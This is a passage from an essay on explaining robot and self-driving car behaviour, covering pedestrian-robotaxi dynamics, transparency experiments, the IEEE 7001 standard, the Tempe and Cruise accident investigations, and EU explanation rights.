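Real robotaxis complicate the rule further. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes a test by Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler at a marked crossing in San Francisco. Each time, he stepped onto the crossing, looked at the approaching car and waited to see whether it would stop. In one week, more than a dozen cars drove past. Waymo said its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. According to Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks*, the company added that a car might not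 stop if the cars beside it don't.

A dozen failures don't give a failure rate without a count of the cars that stopped. But the company's reply does show that "I yield at crossings" would have been a poor description. "I yield to people I expect to cross" would be closer. If someone pauses to see what the car will do, the software may predict that they aren't going to cross, and the car will keep going. A pedestrian who knew about the prediction could signal more clearly. Fowler's answer is that California law requires cars to stop for people in a crossing. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University agrees, and suggests that the cars could stop conspicuously, which might encourage human drivers to do the same. Under that proposal, the designers would change the car to fit the norm, so pedestrians would have less to learn.

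Software updates can also make an old description false. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that cars once known for extreme caution had started to drive more assertively. One Waymo began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian had cleared its front, and he guessed correctly that somebody had changed the programming. Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because passive ones disrupt busy traffic. The company explained one of the changes by a conflict between two rules, that a car shouldn't cross a double yellow line and that it shouldn't block traffic. A Waymo stuck behind a parked delivery truck will now cross the line to get round it, as a person would.

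The third view allows this kind of norm-based answer if the cars really weigh those two rules. The answer would also have helped people more before the update. Human drivers change their habits slowly and one at a time, but a company can change a whole fleet at once, and everything people have learned from watching the cars may then be out of date.

### Taking advantage of a careful machine

A person who can predict a robot can also exploit it. Millard-Ball (2016) argues this in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, using the game of chicken. In the classic version, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who would rather die than lose has an advantage, as long as the other driver knows this.

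Millard-Ball thinks pedestrians and cars play a similar game at crossings. Today pedestrians usually give way even when they have priority, because they have much more to lose and the driver might be drunk or distracted. A self-driving car won't be drunk or distracted, and it obeys the law, so people can step out whenever they like if it has room to brake. They also have a reason to behave unpredictably, since a cautious car will slow down for anyone who might step into the road. Cyclists can safely take up the whole lane, and drivers can cut in front of self-driving cars knowing they will brake.

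In the street-crossing case, for example, suppose a person wants to cross in the middle of a block, where human drivers stop in time 90% of the time. Crossing is then worth −8.2 points on average, so the person walks to the corner. If every car is automated and stops 99.5% of the time, crossing is worth 1.49 points. The person now crosses because the danger has fallen, not because they have become ruder.

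Millard-Ball expects this to slow self-driving cars in dense city centres. Planners might respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or welcome the change and give more streets to pedestrians. So whether this counts as exploitation depends partly on who should have priority on the street.

Some evidence suggests that people do behave this way, though it is mostly indirect. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which pedestrians expected fully automated cars always to stop. When people met a car that seemed to have no driver, they mostly stepped out in front of it without hesitation, but they were more careful if it drove aggressively. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an Australian survey of 493 people, who reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers,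 and thought doing so was less risky. People may be more cautious in real traffic than their survey answers suggest.

Two reports from the streets are more vivid but contain less data, and neither measures how often people exploit real robotaxis. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece, claims that pedestrians, cyclists and drivers in Phoenix are starting to learn that a robotaxi won't insist on its right of way. It gives no figures, and its opening scene, in which a man strolls in front of a Waymo against the signal, is imaginary. Bindley reports that overly passive cars disrupted traffic. People taking advantage of the cars could explain this, but so could a car getting stuck behind a furniture van.

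The cars' safety record doesn't show how often they yield either. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports a study by the research group IIHS, which found that Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four cities. Some pedestrians may reasonably become bolder when they hear this, but a car can also avoid a crash because the pedestrian jumped back.

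A norm can be as easy to exploit as an account of how a robot works. A jaywalker who knows that a self-driving car always stops for people can step out in front of it. If the car also disclosed exactly how far someone must lean over the kerb before it brakes, people could stop traffic without leaving the pavement. Designers have some reason to withhold that distance, but little reason to hide the general rule, because anyone can learn it by watching a few cars.

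Designers could also make a car bluff, for example by creeping forwards as if it might not stop, but always braking in the end. This would work only while people didn't know the car always brakes, so the company would have to give up honest answers about how its cars behave. A pedestrian who believed the bluff and ran might also fall.

*Changing Lanes* prefers to change how people think about the behaviour. It draws a comparison with smoking in restaurants, which became shameful as well as illegal, and suggests pointing out that someone who blocks a robotaxi may be delaying a nurse on the way to work. The car might sound an alarm, or a remote operator might ask the person over a loudspeaker to move. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, also challenge the common argument that cautious cars will invite bullying, and raise the possible role of social control.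 This fits Kuipers's account, in which everyone gains from a norm because nearly everyone follows it; a robot that follows the rules will mostly stand still if the people around it don't.

### Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

People may treat a robot differently just because it is a robot. Researchers often study this with the prisoner's dilemma. Kuipers describes a version in which the police question two prisoners separately. If neither testifies against the other, each gets one year in jail. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other gets four years. If both testify, each gets three years. Each prisoner does better by testifying, whatever the other does, so two selfish prisoners get three years each when they could have had one. Over many rounds, though, players can reward a partner who cooperates and punish one who doesn't.

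In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot. They told some players the truth about their partner and misled others. The bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when people didn't know they were playing with a bot. Players who did know remained biased against bots, even after many rounds with a cooperative one.

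The experiment tested disclosure of the bot's identity, so it isn't evidence against showing how a robot works. Participants didn't learn how the bot chose its moves or hear a rule such as "I cooperate as long as you do". Either might have reduced the bias or made it worse. The hospital robot can't pass as a human porter, so hiding its identity isn't an option. The result does suggest that people may cooperate with a robot less than its behaviour deserves, and that good behaviour alone may not change this.

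### Players who read each other's code

In theory, disclosing the process can greatly help cooperation, as Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player writes a program to make the choice, and each program can read the other's text before it decides. One such program stays silent if the other program is identical to it and testifies otherwise.

If both prisoners submit this program, both programs find a match and each prisoner gets one year. If one submits a different program, hoping to go free, the other's program detects the difference and testifies, so the prisoner who switched gets three or four years. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair of programs is an equilibrium. The prisoners cooperate in a single round, with no shared history or norm and no reason to trust each other. A promise to stay silent couldn't achieve this, because a prisoner can make the promise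 and then testify. A prisoner can't do that with the program, because the text the other side reads also makes the choice.

People can't use this method with robots. A nurse at a door has no time to read a planner's code, and most nurses couldn't understand it. Even an engineer couldn't tell from a learned network's weights whether the robot would give way. Nobody in the corridor could check that the robot was running the published code. The nurse also has no code to show, so the robot can't make its behaviour depend on hers in the same way.

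The last difference explains why disclosure protects Tennenholtz's players but may leave a self-driving car open to exploitation. Each player's program cooperates only with a partner that has also committed itself. The car has to brake for everyone, including pedestrians who have made no commitment and step out just to make it stop.

Watching other copies of a machine is the closest people can get to reading its code. Kuipers points out that if self-driving cars share the same ethical knowledge, the behaviour of one is evidence about the others. A pedestrian who has watched fifty Waymos at a crossing knows more about the next Waymo than they would know about the next human driver after watching fifty others. But that knowledge lasts only until the next software update, and it covers only the conditions the pedestrian has seen.

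### Working alongside a robot

People who supervise robots for a living have more time and training than pedestrians, and they may have to step in when something goes wrong. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), published by the US Army Research Laboratory, presents a widely used model of what these supervisors need to see. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening around you, understanding what it means and being able to predict what will happen next. The model has a level of disclosure for each of these.

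| Level | What the machine shows | What the hospital robot might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its state, goals and proposed actions | "Delivering to the fourth floor by the direct route" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | "The detour takes four minutes longer, and I rate that as worse than the noise" |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is | "Passing the ward in one minute, and will probably arrive by 2.10" |

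Only the second level explains why the robot acts as it does. A norm could appear there as one of the constraints, if the robot used it. The other two levels cover what the robot is doing and what comes next, which is often more useful to someone who has to work around it. Chen and colleagues say that a person short of time may need only the first and third levels. They want people's trust to be calibrated, so they don't expect disclosure always to increase it.

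*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews three research programmes based on this model. In one, people watched for threats in a simulated town while keeping track of a robotic mule that carried supplies. They understood the mule's reasons and predicted its next state better when its display covered all three levels, and they reported no extra workload. Also showing how uncertain the mule was about its information brought no further benefit.

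In another research programme, adding detail to an explanation made it less useful. People guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while software called RoboLeader recommended route changes. Some people got no reason for the recommendations, some got a reason such as "Dense fog ahead", and others also got the age of the report, as in "Dense fog ahead, 1 hour". When people knew little about the alternative route, the plain reason made them less likely to accept bad advice, but those who also saw the age of the report did about as badly as those given no reason. The reviewers suggest that the age was hard to interpret, since the fog could have cleared or thickened in the past hour.

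#### Thirty-four navigators

Ships make a good test because navigators already share detailed norms for avoiding collisions. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues designed a radar display for somebody supervising an automated ship, as groundwork for an experiment, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*. They started with the ship's decision and worked backwards. The simplest display shows the track that the ship plans to follow and the letters "GW", for "give way". A second layer adds the reasoning by showing the vessel on a collision course in red, another vessel that limits the manoeuvre in orange, and the areas where the ship has room to turn. A third adds the inputs, including every vessel detected and the condition of the sensors.

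The label "GW" (give way) expresses a norm. A navigator who knows the collision rules can tell from it which of the two roles the ship has taken, and so which vessel will move out of the way. Someone who doesn't know the rules would need several sentences to learn the same thing. The navigator can use the deeper layers to check whether the ship has chosen the right role.

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 34 navigators interpreted 16 simple and complex traffic situations. Four levels of disclosure varied how much they saw of the decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs of the ship's system. More disclosure improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload, and it cancelled out the effect of complex traffic on that awareness.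 But they took longer to grasp what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning, and the researchers advise caution about using such displays when time is critical.

An explanation of how a machine computes its decisions can help a trained supervisor understand the machine but also slow them down. A few more seconds of reading may not matter to a ship's supervisor, who has minutes to act, but a pedestrian in front of a moving car doesn't have those seconds.

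The benefits also depend on what else people have to do. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 earlier studies. In the nine that measured situation awareness, disclosure either improved it or made no difference. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) found a worse result with 24 US Army aviators, who handled several tasks while an automated system took some over. Displays that showed the system's state and reasons increased the aviators' workload. With plainer displays, they understood the situation better and were better at predicting what came next. Much of the difference is probably because the aviators had to interpret the system on top of their other tasks, whereas interpreting it was the navigators' whole job.

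#### Saying that the rules were weighed

One experiment combined a norm with a little about how the decision was computed. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had 72 students steer a simulated ship with advice from a program called Caskade. Like the hospital robot's planner, Caskade adds up penalties and recommends the option with the lower total. It penalises passing too close to the other ship, straying off course and breaking the collision rules. Those rules favour turning right, but Caskade sometimes recommends a left turn because its total is lower.

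The researchers told the students beforehand that Caskade took all three factors into account. When it correctly advised a left turn, the students followed the advice 61% of the time, compared with 48% in an earlier study where the program ignored the rules. When its advice was wrong, they followed it 68% of the time, compared with 85% in the earlier study. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that people accept a broken rule more readily when they know the machine considered it. This isn't conclusive, because the comparison is between separate studies and both the program and the instructions had changed. In a second experiment, showing how confident Caskade was in each piece of advice made no clear difference.

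This supports the answer favored by the third view, in which a machine admits breaking a norm and says it weighed that norm. As in the ShopWorld study, though, people might have responded just as well to a program that only claimed to use the rules. The students' trust ratings also accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often they followed the program's advice, so an answer that raises trust in a survey may do little to change what people do in a corridor.

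Vogl and colleagues recommend plain displays by default, with the reasoning available at suitable moments or on request. A hospital could do the same with a sign on the robot that shows where it is going and whether it will give way, which is all the nurse with the bed has time to read. The staff member who looks after the robots could open the planner's scores from a desk. A warning such as "may not see people in dark corridors" should go on the sign, where people in the corridor can read it.

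## Which answer is owed to bystanders, users, investigators and courts

A robot could give each audience the kind of answer it can use. People who meet it in a corridor would get a short answer, perhaps with a norm in it, such as a sign for a nurse. Engineers, investigators and courts would get an account of the computation, such as a page of scores for a technician. This may seem to settle the whole dispute, because designers wouldn't have to choose between the two kinds of answer.

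*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) presents a draft transparency standard for all autonomous systems, from toys to loan software. The standard names five groups who need information about these systems: users, the general public (including bystanders), safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each group, it grades a system from 0 (no transparency) to 5 (the most achievable). The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has since published the final version as IEEE 7001-2021.

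### What each group gets

Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of the levels for robots in two of the groups.

| Level | What users get | What accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, users' commands and the robot's movements |
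| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators to visualise the log |

Suppose the hospital robot meets level 3 for both groups. If a nurse asked why it had just passed the ward, it would have to explain. An investigator would find its sensor readings and a record that the robot chose the direct route at 2.03. The scores of 5 and 8 would appear only at level 4.

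The woken patient is a bystander because they weren't using the robot. The levels Winfield and colleagues describe for bystanders start with the robot making clear that it is a machine, then add warnings and information about the data it collects. The "why" function is for users. The standard provides the least explanation to the group that includes the person most likely to complain, although a hospital could let anyone press the button.

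Even users may not get an answer. In a worked example, a fictional company plans a cleaning robot for hospitals. It leaves out the "why" and "what if" functions because the robot has few behaviours, and lights and sounds will show which one is running. Because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn, the company also logs the robot's decisions without the reasons for them. The delivery robot is similar in both respects. If its makers followed this example, it could wake a patient, be unable to explain why to anybody, and leave a log that omits the noise penalty. Winfield and colleagues say that designers should choose the levels of transparency after assessing the ethical risks, so a hospital that had considered sleeping patients might choose differently.

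The standard defines transparency as information that is honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and presented in a form meaningful to the recipient. This definition applies to all five groups, so the detail and form of the answer can vary, but it must always be true of the robot. "The detour would have taken four minutes longer" meets the definition for a patient, but if the planner has no input for cargo, "Urgent medicine comes before quiet hours" doesn't meet it for anyone.

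Who is asking should affect only how long the answer is and whether designers put it on a sign or in a file. It doesn't justify giving the patient one reason and the engineer another. If the robot chose its route by ranked rules, the patient could hear the rule and the engineer could read the comparison of routes, and both would learn about the same decision. With the original planner, the two answers contradict each other.

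A false answer to the patient can also keep investigators from ever reading the log. They will investigate a death whatever the robot says, but if the patient only had one bad night, nobody will check the log unless the patient complains, and a patient who believes the false answer may not.

### A flight recorder for robots

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. It would keep a time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, how it moved and relevant data about its internal state, including its decisions. In *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems* (2018), they explain that they take aviation as their model because people trust airliners, partly because regulators certify them strictly and partly because investigators examine accidents publicly. They suggest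 a similar regulator for driverless cars, with its own accident investigation branch, and stress that people have to see its investigations as impartial.

The recorder is mainly for those investigators. Lawyers and expert witnesses can use the investigators' findings. In the cleaning robot example, the public can learn what data the robot stores and why, but doesn't receive the log. Privacy is a good reason for this limit in a hospital, where a log of the robot's surroundings could show who was in which bed.

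The IEEE standard's drafters disagreed about whether a log should contain only raw data or also an explanation. Raw data may mean little to the reader, but a system-generated explanation is an interpretation and could be biased or wrong. This is a particular problem at level 4 with robots that write out their reasons. For example, a recorder in a car run by the driving model ORION would have accurately recorded reasons that didn't explain the car's driving. For a robot whose behavior is learned, investigators would need the exact inputs and software version so that they could rerun the decision with one fact changed.

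### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo running Uber's self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing the car with a human operator behind the wheel. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct how its software had classified her.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
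|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, but not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Nowhere and along the left lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but now partly in the car's lane |
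| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she wasn't at a crosswalk and its designers hadn't accounted for people who cross elsewhere.

The car planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. It then held back from braking for one second, which was meant to give it time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but it didn't alert the operator during that second. It then sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually, because it was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe.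 The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph, and braked after it.

Nobody could have learned most of this by watching the car. In the video from its forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, so a viewer might conclude that the car had no time to react. According to the log, the car had detected her more than three seconds before that. At 3.9 seconds before the impact, it was about 243 feet away. At 45 mph, and within the software's limits on braking, it needed roughly 140 feet to stop. The speed record could also mislead, since the car slowed by nearly 6 mph before the impact because it had planned a right turn at the next junction.

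The NTSB found that Herzberg's crossing violated Arizona law, so Uber could also have given a truthful norm-based answer, that she was crossing where pedestrians aren't allowed to. Other pedestrians and Uber's engineers would have learned nothing from that answer about the discarded history or the second without braking. Günther and Kasirzadeh made the same point about the Boeing 737 Max, but in Tempe the investigators could trace the fault almost from one tenth of a second to the next.

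A complete account of a robot's computation can still leave out much of why someone died. The log showed that the software had suppressed braking, but the investigators had to learn the reason from Uber, which worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Many of the board's findings were about people. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one, rarely checked what operators were doing, and switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided hitting her in 17.

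The investigators also depended on Uber, which supplied the data and a playback of it. They could check the car's speed against Volvo's separate recorders, but those did not record how Uber's software had classified Herzberg. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told the board that its revised software would have identified her correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This kind of test can show whether a repair works, but Uber ran it and reported the result itself.

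### San Francisco, 2023

That dependence matters more when a company has something to hide. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

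Cruise soon had a video of the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the company showed it only the footage up to the first stop, which Cruise disputed. Lawyers whom Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its staff had tried to play regulators the full video instead of telling them about the dragging, and that a poor internet connection had probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. Cruise's early written reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. The state suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

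The car's recorder had worked, but the record didn't reach the regulators because the company controlled what they saw and heard about it. An ethical black box would have the same weakness unless investigators could take the data themselves, or the law punished companies for withholding it, as it did in this case a year later.

The dragging is also a hard case for the view that robots may cite the norms they used. The car pulled over because of a sensible rule, to move out of traffic after a crash, so "I pulled over to clear the road" would have been a faithful, norm-based answer. But the pedestrian and the investigators needed to know that the software had misjudged where she was, which only a record of what it had detected could show.

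### What European law requires

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. The EU Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the court's ruling on what the firm had to tell her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

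The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. Giving her a complex formula or a description of every step of the computation would not be enough, because neither would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. The firm also could not use the computation's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

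The judges reason from the explanation's purpose. The GDPR lets people contest certain automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding what led to them. That favours an account of the process in plain words. "5 against 8" would fail, while "I would have gone round the ward if that had taken only two minutes" is close to what the judges had in mind. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude an argument somebody composes afterwards to show that a decision was right, which is what Muralidharan and Savulescu would offer.

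Dun & Bradstreet had already given the customer information similar to that false sentence about medicine. It suggested that her credit was very good, although, according to the Austrian court, the actual assessment had found her unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice said that, if so, the firm had to explain how it had reached the actual result.

#### The right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*).

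The right covers only systems listed in Annex III. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives examples, including systems for employment, education, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Article 86 excludes one entry on the list, critical infrastructure, which includes systems that help manage road traffic. A comment from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the right is narrower still, because it matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide one.

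In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, while the first three sections of Chapter III start later. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, so it appears to be in force already. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and for Annex III those rules start on 2 December 2027, so the right is probably of little use before then.

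#### In a corridor or a street

Neither right is likely to help the woken patient. The hospital robot added up minutes and disturbed wards, and used no personal data. One interrupted night probably isn't a significant enough effect for the GDPR right to apply. A delivery robot's choice of route isn't among the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Article 86 of the Act also assumes that an organisation makes a decision after seeing the software's output, but here the robot drove past the ward without any such decision.

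A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi has a better argument under the GDPR. The effect on them is significant, and the car's images of them may be personal data. But a court would have to accept that failing to brake is a decision about that person in the same sense as refusing them a phone contract. The right would apply more clearly if a security robot recognised someone's face and refused to let them in.

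EU law does more to provide records for the authorities. Many robots count as machinery, and the new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a legislative update from the trade association AREA (2026). The July amendments, published in full on EUR-Lex, remove AI in machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It must reflect provisions including those on keeping logs and reporting serious incidents, but it doesn't have to reflect Article 86.

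People injured by a robot can also sue. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new directive on defective products, which lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once the injured person has made a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, the court can presume that the product was defective. This rule would have been useful against a company that withheld a video. The directive covers only injury and damage to property, so it won't help someone who has just lost a night's sleep.

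A patient in Vienna can demand an explanation when software refuses them a phone contract, but probably not when a hospital robot wakes them up. The hospital could choose to explain the robot's decision.

### Secrecy, and what makers could publish instead

Companies have real reasons not to disclose everything. A competitor could copy a planner from a full description. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy is often a system's first line of defence against attackers, and that an explanation can reveal private facts about somebody else. Knowing the exact distance at which a car brakes for a pedestrian would also help anyone who wanted to stop traffic.

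These reasons justify limiting who sees the details, but they don't justify giving anyone a false reason, and they rarely justify silence. The Court of Justice took a similar approach to trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case. A firm that claims a secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a business secret. Disclosure to an authority works only if the authority can understand what it receives, and a regulator with no engineers would learn little from a network's weights.

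In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) argue that makers should tell the public what a system is for, how its designers turned that goal into something measurable, and how well the system does in tests. They call this design publicity. It doesn't require anyone to trace a particular decision through the software, so it can work even for a black box.

Their complaint about explanations of single decisions also applies to the answer that the Court of Justice suggested. Someone who learns that a higher income would have got them a loan still doesn't know why the lender relies on income, or whether it should. Discrimination like that of Sam's bank may be visible only across many decisions. Loi and colleagues therefore write for the public, who have to decide whether a system is acceptable, rather than for one person who wants a different result.

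The hospital robot's published account could fit on a page. It would say that the robot's goal is to deliver supplies quickly without disturbing patients more than necessary, that its designers measure this with penalties for delay and noise, and that the planner ignores what the robot is carrying. It would also report how many wards a month the robot disturbed in tests while carrying medicine, and how many while carrying laundry. Before the robot woke anyone, a patients' group could read this and object that the planner should consider cargo. The hospital would reveal little that a competitor could use.

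Uber could have published a similar page. "Avoid pedestrians" was presumably one of its goals, but the software its designers wrote to meet that goal made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. Anyone in Tempe who read about that gap would have had reason to object to the road tests. But a company might never disclose such a gap voluntarily, and it can disclose only the gaps it knows about. Regulators would have to specify which situations companies must test, and check the results.

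Loi and colleagues go further and argue that if a system pursues justifiable goals to a justifiable degree, and its owners use it consistently, then all its decisions are justified, even those based on mistaken predictions. That may be reasonable for loans, where no lender can predict every default. It is harder to accept for a car on the street, where the person harmed by a mistake may never have agreed to the system or heard of its goals. That person would still be entitled to ask what the car had detected, and in Tempe the answer led Uber to change how its software tracked people and when it braked.
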